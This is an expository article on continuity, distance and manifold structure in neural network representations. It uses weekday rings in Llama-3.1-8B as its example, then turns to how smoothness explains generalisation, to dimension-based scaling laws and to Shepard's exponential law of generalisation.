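# Continuity, distance and manifold structure in the representations neural networks learn

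## What continuity, distance and manifolds mean for a network's representations

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another. The list a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, also called an activation vector. A list of n numbers specifies a point in n-dimensional space, so every representation has a position. Much of the research on what networks learn therefore uses spatial descriptions, such as two words lying close together or the years of a century lying along a curve.

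Describing a network's representations geometrically involves several assumptions, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that different inputs map to different points. A much stronger one is that the distance between two points measures how similar the two inputs are, which can be false even when the weaker assumptions are true. Mathematicians have names for the levels of structure involved (set, topology, metric, manifold) and for the maps that preserve them.

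### One sentence inside a language model

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) run sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose weights Meta has published. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the example sentence has eight. According to *VASAE* (2026), the model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

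For each token the model looks up one row of a large table, the embedding matrix, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. That row is the token's embedding, and "Monday" gets the same row in every sentence. The layers then add to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

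h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where the attention term brings in information from other positions in the sentence and the feed-forward term is a further calculation at that one position. The running total h is the residual stream. After layer 32 the model rescales the last token's vector to a standard size and multiplies it by a second table to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

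One pass through the model therefore produces 32 activation vectors for each of the eight tokens, plus the eight embeddings. In this kind of model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at "Monday" therefore contains nothing about the train, and the vector at the full stop can depend on the whole sentence.

"The representation of Monday" thus refers to whichever vector the researchers chose to measure. Two studies describe a ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, but they measure different vectors. Gupta and colleagues intervene on the vector at the weekday's own position in layer 2, using an average over many sentences for each day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ask the model questions like "What day is two days after Monday?", take vectors from layer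 28, and average over all questions with the same answer.

The word "embedding" also commonly refers to the single vector that an embedding model produces for a whole text or image.

### Sets and topologies

As a bare set, the weekdays are seven labels, and any two of them are either the same or different, with no other relation between them. The maps that preserve a bare set are therefore the one-to-one maps, which never send two different elements to the same place.

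Language models pass this test. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. It is not zero everywhere, because the weights can be chosen by hand to separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the set where the distance is zero with probability one, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

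The proof assumes exact real numbers, whereas actual models compute with finite precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes this gap and sketches an extension of the result to output probabilities. Even with exact arithmetic, the theorem doesn't constrain how a model arranges its representations of prompts, so a model that scattered them at random would still satisfy it.

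A topology adds information about what is connected to what, and continuous maps are the ones that respect it. A map f is continuous at a point x if, for any output tolerance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x lands within ε of f(x). A continuous map can bend and stretch a set but cannot tear it. If the map is also one-to-one and its inverse is continuous, it is a homeomorphism, and the set and its image have the same connected pieces, holes and branching points.

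The condition on the inverse matters for weekdays. If we lay the week out as a line from the start of Monday up to the end of Sunday and bend it into a circle, the bending is continuous and one-to-one. Its inverse is not continuous, because it cuts the circle at midnight on Sunday and sends two moments a minute apart, on either side of the cut, to opposite ends of the line. A line and a loop have different topologies, while a circle, an ellipse and a crumpled rubber band all have the same one.

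Calling the weekdays a loop in this sense means claiming that there are further points between the seven days. The seven points alone have the same topology whether they are in a ring, in a row or scattered, and every map from a set of isolated points is trivially continuous. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the claim that the in-between points correspond to meaningful values of the concept. Drawing a curve through the days is no evidence for this assumption, since a smooth closed curve can be drawn through any seven points in any order.

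Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, turn the idea into a hypothesis about features, the properties of an input that a network represents. They suppose that a feature's values correspond continuously and one-to-one to the directions that represent them. If the values fill a closed interval, the representations must form a curve, and if the values form a circle, the representations must form a loop. The hypothesis also covers features with separate values, so a feature with only seven values is represented by seven separate points.

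Nikolaou and colleagues show that smooth components are enough to make a transformer's final vector an analytic, and hence continuous, function of the input embeddings. But a continuous function can still be very steep, so a tiny change in the embeddings can change the network's answer.

Topology can also be a poor guide to what a network has learned. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) states that when inputs lie on a manifold, the activations form a manifold with the same topology, under weak constraints. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) adds that large classes of weight changes preserve this topology, while distances change continuously with the weights. By this argument, learning mostly changes the distances. The argument assumes that the inputs form a continuous space, which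 is not obviously true of text.

### Distances

A metric is a rule d that gives a number for every pair of points and obeys these axioms:

- d(x, y) is zero when x and y are the same point and positive otherwise.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour never shortens the trip.

Many rules can define distance between the days of the week. One sets the distance between any two different days to 1, which makes them seven unrelated points. Another counts steps around the week in the shorter direction, so Monday is 1 from Sunday and 3 from both Thursday and Friday. A third could count the step between Friday and Saturday as 2, to mark the start of the weekend. The second and third rules place the days in the same order around a loop, but with different spacing.

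A correspondence that preserves all distances is an isometry. If it multiplies them all by the same factor, like a map drawn to scale, it is a scaled isometry. Both conditions are far stronger than homeomorphism, and real representations can be homeomorphic to what they represent without meeting either. For example, Modell and colleagues find that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, represents the years of the twentieth century in nearly perfect order along a curve, but with recent years spaced farther apart than early ones.

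Activation vectors come with a metric for free, the Euclidean distance ‖u − v‖, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their numbers. The other common yardstick is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, and subtracting it from 1 does not give a metric. For three vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the quantity 1 − cos is 0.29 for each short hop and 1 for the whole trip, so the detour is shorter than the direct route. The angle itself does obey the triangle inequality.

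In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a model could represent the weekdays as seven perpendicular vectors of length 1 instead of arranging them in a ring. Each vector would be √2 ≈ 1.41 from every other, which reproduces the rule that all days are equally unrelated. The model could not do this for its whole vocabulary, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 201,088 tokens but only 2,880 numbers per vector, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so some tokens must have a nonzero cosine similarity. Whether those tokens are related words has to be tested empirically.

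### Manifolds and shortest paths

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension near each of its points. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, because a short enough piece of it looks like part of a line, and the surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional one. If the surrounding space has a metric, we can measure the length of a path on the manifold by cutting the path into small pieces and adding up their lengths. The shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold is a geodesic, and its length is the geodesic distance between them.

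Put the seven weekdays at equal steps on a circle of radius 1, with the centre at the origin. Neighbours are 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart. From Monday, the other days lie at these distances:

| Day | Steps | Along the circle | Straight across | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday or Sunday | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday or Saturday | 2 | 1.80 | 1.56 | −0.22 |
| Thursday or Friday | 3 | 2.69 | 1.95 | −0.90 |

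Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is when measured along the circle, but only 2.25 times as far in a straight line. Both columns are valid metrics and put the days in the same order, but only the distances along the circle are proportional to the number of days between them in the weekly cycle. The straight line is about 3% shorter than the path along the circle for neighbouring days and 28% shorter for days three steps apart. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that, on a manifold of bounded curvature, a straight line approximates the geodesic well between close points but may fail to between distant ones.

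The two routes also pass through different points. The midpoint of the route from Monday to Thursday along the circle lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, while the midpoint of the straight line is 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. This difference matters when researchers steer a model, which means changing its activations while it runs to change its output.

Another drawback of cosine similarity is that it depends on where the origin is. Moving the whole circle 3 units off the origin, at right angles to its plane, leaves every distance in the table unchanged but raises the cosine similarity of Monday and Thursday from −0.90 to 0.81.

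Modell and colleagues prove that cosine similarity can still reveal the right distances if, for nearby values of a feature, it equals g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. It doesn't have to equal g(d²) for values that are far apart. Under this condition, every path on the manifold has the length of the matching path through the feature's values, times the constant √(−2g′(0)). For the circle centred on the origin, with d in steps, g′(0) is −0.403 and the constant is 0.90, the length of one step in the table.

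The circle here is an idealized definition, but measured representations of weekdays come fairly close to it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues find neighbouring days between 44° and 60° apart.

### Where the structure is supposed to be

Someone who says that similar things are close together may be talking about the data, the concepts, the activations or the output probabilities. Each can have its own metric, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others without further argument.

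Distances between words as text, such as differences in spelling, have little to do with meaning. Turning "Monday" into "Friday" takes three letter changes and turning it into "Tuesday" takes four, so Friday is closer to Monday in spelling than Tuesday is. The statistics of which words occur together have a different structure, and Wurgaft and colleagues cite evidence that these statistics reflect the similarity between days. The manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie near low-dimensional manifolds, is also a claim about data.

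The calendar supplies an obvious metric for days of the week, and people seem to use it. Wurgaft and colleagues cite research in which people who got the current day wrong most often named a neighbouring one. But an obvious metric can be the wrong one to test a network's representations against. For years in GPT-2 small, Modell and colleagues get a much better fit when they measure distance on a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year the model was released.

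Comparing output probabilities requires a distance between distributions. Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which for distributions p and q equals √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), with the sum running over the possible answers. Suppose a model gives the correct day of the week probability 0.8 and each of its neighbours 0.1. The distributions for two days are then 0.66 apart at one step, 0.95 at two and 1 at three, so the order of the week is visible in the outputs. If the model were always certain, every two different days would be at distance 1 and the order would be lost, because the loop in the outputs exists only in the probability the model gives to wrong answers.

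Output distances can also give a second metric on the activations, in which two vectors are close when they lead to similar predictions. Strictly, this breaks the first axiom, because two different vectors with identical predictions would be at distance zero. This distance can differ greatly from the Euclidean one. The model rescales its last vector before reading it out, so doubling every number in that vector moves the point a long way but leaves the predictions practically unchanged. Euclidean distance also has a weakness, since the coordinates it depends on are not unique, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out.

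Activation vectors always lie in a space with a Euclidean distance, whether the network is trained or has random weights. It is uncertain whether that distance, or another, corresponds to similarity in the world or in how the network processes its inputs. Modell and colleagues call the meaning of distance in representation space an open question in their field. Gupta and colleagues set a separate, two-part test for continuity. The points between the representations of a concept's known values must occur when the model processes ordinary inputs, and they must affect its behaviour as intermediate values of the concept would.

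## Why smoothness makes generalisation possible

After training, most of the inputs a network receives are new, and it has to respond to them using what it learned from others. One explanation of how any learning system can do this depends on distance, which is a practical reason to care whether the distances between representations are meaningful.

Suppose a village has no weather station and we want to know its temperature. The argument goes:

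1. The right answer changes slowly with distance. In this region, say, temperatures differ by at most 0.1 °C per kilometre.
2. New cases lie near old ones. There is a station 8 km from the village.
3. So old answers predict new ones. The station's reading is within 0.8 °C of the village's temperature.

To state this generally, write f(x) for the right answer to input x and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. Suppose that for every pair of inputs

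|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

The smallest L that makes this true is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. If we predict the value of f at a new input x by copying f(xᵢ) from the nearest training example xᵢ, the error is |f(xᵢ) − f(x)|. The inequality limits this error to at most L · d(xᵢ, x), which is called the nearest-neighbour bound.

Real labels contain noise, so a prediction copied from the nearest example includes that example's noise. Averaging the labels of the k nearest examples reduces the noise but brings in examples from farther away. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) shows that, apart from noise, the average is off by at most L times the distance to the farthest of the k examples, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the true function. The method chooses k for each new input to balance the error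 from noise against the error from distance.

A similar bound applies to neural networks, although they do not look up neighbours. Let g be the function a network has learned, with Lipschitz constant K, and suppose it gives the right answer on every training example. Then g(x) differs from g(xᵢ) by at most K · d(xᵢ, x), and g(xᵢ) equals f(xᵢ), which differs from f(x) by at most L · d(xᵢ, x). The error at x is therefore at most (K + L) · d(xᵢ, x). In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) prove a bound of this kind for a network's average error on new data. Their bound requires both the learned function and the true function to be smooth.

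### How many examples the argument needs

Dividing a square with sides of length 1 into cells of side 0.1 and putting one example in the middle of each takes 100 examples. The same spacing takes 1,000 examples in a cube and ten billion in ten dimensions. Even then, a point can be farther from its nearest example than in the square, since the corner of a cell is 0.07 from its centre in two dimensions and 0.16 in ten. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of examples by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

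This exponential growth is the curse of dimensionality. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. A grid with spacing 0.1 over all possible images of that size would need 10^3072 images.

Having more than one derivative helps. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out the best rate at which any method's error can fall as the number of examples grows. For the squared error the rate is

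n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input dimensions, and s is the number of times the target function can be differentiated. (Stone's theorem is about the error itself, which has half this exponent.) "Best" refers to the hardest functions with s derivatives, so a particular function may be easier. Lipschitz functions behave like the case s = 1, which gives n^(−2/(2+d)), and Kpotufe nearly reaches this rate by averaging neighbours.

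The formula tells us how much more data it takes to make the squared error ten times smaller:

| Input dimensions d | One derivative (s = 1) | Ten derivatives (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 13 times |
| 10 | 1 million times | 32 times |
| 100 | 10^51 times | 1 million times |

The exponent depends only on the ratio d/s, so a function of 100 variables with ten derivatives is as hard, by this measure, as a function of ten variables with one derivative.

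The d in these formulas can be smaller than the number of coordinates in the data. If the inputs lie along a curve of length 10, then 100 evenly spaced examples put every point of the curve within 0.05 of an example, whether the curve sits in three dimensions or three thousand. Kpotufe proves that averaging neighbours benefits from this without having to estimate the dimension. He measures dimension by the fraction of the data in a ball that drops out when the ball's radius halves, which is half on a curve, three quarters on a surface, and 1 − 1/2^d in d dimensions. This intrinsic dimension replaces d in the rate, and it can differ from place to place.

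The result also applies beyond manifolds, for example to vectors with at most d non-zero entries, which count as d-dimensional under this definition however many entries they have in total. For data on a manifold, *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) gives a rate that holds across the whole manifold at once, and the dimension of the surrounding space again does not appear in the exponent. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) notes that comparable results exist for neural networks.

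### Parity and the choice of distance

Some target functions are not smooth at all under the obvious distance. One example is parity on strings of 20 bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The obvious distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. Changing any single bit flips the parity, so all 20 of a string's nearest neighbours have the opposite value.

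There are 1,048,576 such strings. If we know the answer for all but one of them and copy the missing answer from a nearest neighbour, we will always be wrong. If only a random half of the strings are labelled, we will still be wrong almost every time, because only about one string in a million has no labelled string among its 20 neighbours.

The nearest-neighbour bound still holds here, but it is useless. The Lipschitz constant is 1 and a new string is at least 1 away from any example, so the bound allows an error of 1, which is the largest error possible when every answer is 0 or 1.

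Representing each string by the number of ones it contains puts the million strings on 21 points along a line. Neighbouring points still have opposite answers, so the target changes as sharply as before. But 21 examples, one per point, are enough to answer every string, because each new string shares a point with an example. Dividing the count by 2 and keeping only the remainder leaves two points, so two examples are enough. The bound is the product of a Lipschitz constant and a distance, and a representation can help by reducing either one. In the milder case of adding hours on a clock, the answer jumps from 12 back to 1, and placing the numbers on a circle removes the jump.

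The distance therefore has to suit the task, and no single distance between inputs suits every task. A network can address this by computing a representation first. The bound then applies to distances between representations and to how fast the right answer changes between them. For parity, though, computing a useful representation means counting the ones, which is most of the computation. The smoothness argument explains why a good representation makes the remaining step easy, but not how a network finds that representation.

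### Smoothness on the training set comes for free

It is also easy to make labels vary smoothly with the representation on a training set without learning anything that generalises. If no input appears twice with different labels, each training input can be represented by its own label. Nearby representations then have similar labels, and the map from representation to label has a Lipschitz constant of 1. This works for parity, and equally well for labels assigned by coin toss.

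A trained network may do something close to this. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) notes that many modern models reach zero or nearly zero training error, and often predict new data well even when many of the training labels are wrong. At the output of such a network, training inputs with the same label lie close together almost by definition, so finding them close together shows only that the training succeeded.

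Smoothness helps a network generalise only if it extends to inputs the network did not train on. A lookup table that returns the right answer for each training input and 0 for everything else has no training error. But its answer can jump from 1 to 0 between a training input and a new one arbitrarily close to it, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant K when the inputs fill a continuous space. The theorem of Bahri and colleagues excludes the table because it applies only to learned functions that are Lipschitz over the whole data manifold. The corresponding test for a representation is to take inputs from outside the training set, find the training inputs with the nearest representations, and check whether the right answers for the new inputs are close to those for their neighbours.

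### Whether new inputs lie near old ones

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue against the idea that networks work by interpolating between their training examples. They define interpolation using the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For three points in a plane, the hull is the triangle with those corners. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie inside.

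Their theoretical case starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost surely outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions this threshold is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made a similar point, on the grounds that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body is near its boundary. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of a ball's volume is in the outermost 5% of its radius. If there are fewer points than dimensions, the hull is flat and a new point will almost never lie in it, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains.

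A low intrinsic dimension does not reduce the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the convex hull of the data. When Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through more and more dimensions, this number still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve.

They found the same with real images. ResNet-18, an image classifier, represents each image by 512 numbers, and they checked whether test images were inside the hull using 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers chosen at random. On ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs, 90% of test images were inside the hull in 10 dimensions, 26% in 20 and 1% in 30. An untrained copy of the network gave 91%, 30% and 3%, so training had not moved new images into the hull. Since networks still classify images outside the hull well, they conclude that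 successful prediction doesn't depend on being inside it.

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't undermine the smoothness argument, which requires new points to be near old ones, not inside their hull. If 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, any other point on the circle lies outside their hull but within about 0.003 of one of them. The centre of the circle is inside the hull but at a distance of 1 from every training point. A learner that copies the answer of the nearest training point would do well on new points on the circle and could do badly at the centre.

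Two papers reply in other ways. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) argues that activations lie in a curved low-dimensional space inside the larger one, and that a network might be interpolating within it. On the circle, the coordinate would be the angle, and a new angle does lie between two old ones. Selecting 30 of the 512 numbers would not reveal such a coordinate. Showing that a network interpolates this way would require finding the coordinates it uses. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull, even with 64 features per image, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". The smoothness argument needs the distance to the nearest example. Distance from the hull is a different measure, but it is closer to what the argument needs than whether an image falls inside the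 hull.

Near neighbours also become rarer as dimension increases. If a million points are scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1, the typical distance from the centre to the nearest point is 0.0008 in two dimensions, 0.24 in ten and 0.87 in a hundred. If inputs varied in 100 independent ways, a million examples would leave most new inputs far from all of them, and the argument from smoothness would fail even for new inputs inside the convex hull of the examples. The argument can only work if the intrinsic dimension is low or the target is extremely smooth.

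### Predicting scaling laws from dimension

If error depends on the distance between examples, and that distance depends on the dimension of the data, then dimension should affect how quickly networks improve as they grow. Researchers have found that a network's loss, its average prediction error on new data, falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters N, so that loss ∝ N^(−α). Such relations are called scaling laws. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) tried to derive the exponent α from geometry in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*.

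Sharma and Kaplan start with a model that divides a d-dimensional space into N cubes of side s, so that N = s^(−d). If the model gives one constant answer in each cube, its errors are proportional to s, and its squared error is proportional to s², which equals N^(−2/d). If it instead fits a sloping plane in each cube and the target is smooth, the errors are on the order of s² and the squared error is on the order of s⁴, which equals N^(−4/d). Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces like these. Sharma and Kaplan therefore predict that α, the exponent with which loss falls as a network grows, is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data as the network represents it. If the target has a simpler structure, α could be larger.

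The prediction was accurate when they could control the dimension. They made "teacher" networks with random weights and between 2 and 19 inputs, trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them, and measured the intrinsic dimension of the students' last-layer activations. This dimension closely matched 4/α. They also built a teacher by adding the outputs of separate teachers, each with its own inputs. The intrinsic dimensions added up, but α depended on the largest of them, as the theory predicts for a network that can learn each part separately. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 also fitted the prediction.

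Language models did not fit the equality α = 4/d. The published exponent α was 0.076, which would imply an intrinsic dimension d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 for GPT-2 small, using the last token of each of 10,000 texts. A dimension of 90 would predict an exponent of at most 0.044 in the generic case. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.076 and nearly 6 million times as many with 0.044. The result is consistent with Sharma and Kaplan's inequality, α ≥ 4/d, but they say that they had hoped for equality and don't know why it fails. Their estimator is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

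Bahri and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the amount of training data. With D examples on a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is of order D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be proportional to 1/d. The exponent again followed 4/d for teacher and student networks, but Bahri and colleagues call the relationship "less clear" for standard image datasets. The exponent changed a lot when they altered the images or added noise to them, but not when they merged the classes into broader ones, which fits a theory in which the inputs set the exponent.

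*Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still calls it unclear how theories of this kind apply to language models. One difficulty is that the exponent depends on how researchers fit it. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss levels off above zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving this floor out of the fit can make the exponent less than half as large as it should be. Sharma and Kaplan's 0.076 comes from a fit without a floor. Doubling it would lower 4/α to about 26, even farther from 90.

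*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses exponents from later training runs, which balanced model size against data, and a formula with 2/α instead of 4/α. It arrives at a dimension of about 5.7 for language. The available figures now cover a very wide range:

| Dimension for language | How obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 5.7 | 2/α, from later scaling curves | *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* |
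| about 7 | measured, all tokens from one passage | Sharma and Kaplan |
| 15–22 | measured, models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* |
| about 53 | 4/α, from earlier scaling curves | Sharma and Kaplan |
| over 90 | measured, last tokens of different texts | Sharma and Kaplan |

Inferring the dimension from the scaling exponent cannot test the theory, because any exponent corresponds to some dimension. A test requires measuring the dimension separately, and existing measurements differ by more than the theory allows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) measures it separately in models that send each token through only some of their parts. But its data-scaling runs used at most 800,000 tokens, which is very few for a language model, and its estimates of the theory's parameter β from model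 size and from data differ slightly.

Dimension does predict scaling in some settings where researchers control it. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. On 113 artificial curved manifolds, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, compared with 9% for curvature alone. In the language model Gemma, dimension and curvature change together from layer to layer, and curvature was the strongest single predictor.

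A more basic problem is that power laws also appear when the data has no smooth structure. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks over a graph of about 8,000 randomly connected nodes. Each node is a token, and the network predicts the next one. Knowing where a walk can go from one node gives almost no information about where it can go from another, so no arrangement of the nodes in space would make the correct predictions vary smoothly. The loss still followed power laws, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. They conclude that the manifold explanation appears not to apply to sequences of separate tokens like these. Sharma and Kaplan could answer that their manifold is in the activations, which are continuous even when tokens are not. Even so, a power law by itself is not evidence of a smooth data manifold.

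Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict scaling exponents for language without using dimension. They say that no earlier theory had quantitatively predicted these exponents for a modern language model trained on real text. They start from the fact that tokens far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, and it takes a lot of data to tell a weak correlation from chance.

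If the correlation between tokens n positions apart shrinks as n^(−β), a model trained on P tokens can detect correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)), because the random noise is of order P^(−1/2). If the remaining uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its floor as n^(−γ), then substituting this distance for n shows that the loss above the floor is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

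Both β and γ describe the text, though the team used trained models to estimate γ. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, they found γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should then let a model use about 3.7 times as much context and cut the excess loss by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection improved at rates consistent with these predictions. However, these models used only a few tens of tokens of context, and it is unknown whether the theory holds for the far larger datasets and contexts of commercial models.

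The theory also assumes that once a model can detect which earlier tokens matter, it quickly learns to use them. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this held for contexts of up to 12 tokens in a transformer trained on TinyStories. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that cannot learn their own features, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, which exposes these models to the curse of dimensionality.

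## Similarity as distance

The smoothness argument takes the distance between inputs as given. Psychologists have instead inferred how far apart two stimuli are for a person or animal from how readily it extends a response from one to the other.

Physical differences are a poor measure of similarity. Guttman and Kalish (1956) trained pigeons on coloured light. According to *Avian Visual Cognition*, their results suggest that light of 560 nanometres is more similar to light of 550 than light of 540 is, although both differ from it by 10. Generalisation can even increase with physical distance. *Universal law of generalization (1)* (Hong, 2024) gives the examples of tones an octave apart and hues at opposite ends of the spectrum.

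### Shepard's exponential law

Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that such irregularities disappear once we place the stimuli in a suitable psychological space. In that space, the probability g of generalising from one stimulus to another falls approximately exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = e^(−λd)

If g is one half at some distance, it is a quarter at twice that distance and an eighth at three times.

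To find the space, Shepard starts from the probability pᵢⱼ that stimulus i gets the response people have learned for stimulus j. He turns these probabilities into a measure of generalisation,

gᵢⱼ = √(pᵢⱼ pⱼᵢ / (pᵢᵢ pⱼⱼ))

Nonmetric multidimensional scaling then moves points in a space of few dimensions until, as nearly as possible, pairs with higher g are closer together. It requires g to fall with distance but does not specify the shape of the curve.

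When generalisation is plotted against distances computed from the same generalisation data, the shape of the curve is a real finding if a space of few dimensions fits the order of the pairs well. With 120 stimuli, there are 7,140 pairs to put in order, but placing 120 points in four dimensions takes only 480 numbers. A good fit therefore leaves little room to adjust the distances to produce a particular curve.

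Shepard found the same shape for geometric figures, speech sounds and Morse code signals, and for colours in both people and pigeons. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports it for bees that had learned a location from a landmark. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of this evidence comes from small sets of simple, artificial stimuli.

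Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on photographs, using 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They took 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were. They also collected 390,819 judgements from 2,406 people on questions such as how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme, given that the animal in another had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could answer from technical knowledge. They compared an exponential curve with a straight line, a quadratic and a flexible curve, and concluded that the law holds for these images too. Their exponential includes an added constant, which lets it level off above or below zero. Shepard's formula has no such constant, so they tested a looser version of the law.

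The exponential law seems to fail for stimuli that are hard to tell apart, and experiments by Nosofsky (1986) appeared to contradict it. In *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification* (1986), Shepard conjectured that these experiments, which involved long training on very similar stimuli, had measured noise in perception more than generalisation. Such noise turns the exponential into a bell-shaped curve, which is flat near zero distance, where the exponential is steepest.

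### Deriving the exponential

Shepard also explained why generalisation should follow this curve. Suppose a bird eats a berry of a new kind and finds it edible. Berries vary along one dimension, say colour, and the edible ones fill an interval of it. The bird knows that this interval contains the berry it ate, but not where the interval starts or how long it is. (Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces likewise treats concepts as regions.)

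Suppose the first berry is at 0 and a new one is at x. If the interval has length s, its left end could be anywhere from −s to 0, and we assume all these positions are equally likely. The interval reaches x only if its left end is between x − s and 0, a stretch of length s − x. So the chance that the new berry is edible is 1 − x/s when s is greater than x, and zero otherwise.

The bird doesn't know s, so we average over possible lengths. If their probability density is λ²s·e^(−λs), the average is

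g(x) = ∫ₓ^∞ (1 − x/s) λ²s e^(−λs) ds = λ² ∫ₓ^∞ (s − x) e^(−λs) ds = e^(−λx)

In the last step, substituting u = s − x turns the integral into e^(−λx) times the integral of u·e^(−λu) from zero to infinity, and this remaining integral equals 1/λ².

This density can be derived by assuming that, before the bird eats anything, the density of lengths is proportional to e^(−λs), the distribution that requires the fewest assumptions beyond an average length. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan call this starting assumption the most reasonable one for an individual with no advance information about size or shape. An interval's probability of containing the first berry is proportional to its length, which adds the factor s.

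Other assumptions about length often make little difference. The table gives the probability of generalising under three of them, each with an average length of 10:

| Distance x | Every length is 10 | Lengths spread evenly from 0 to 20 | Density λ²s·e^(−λs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
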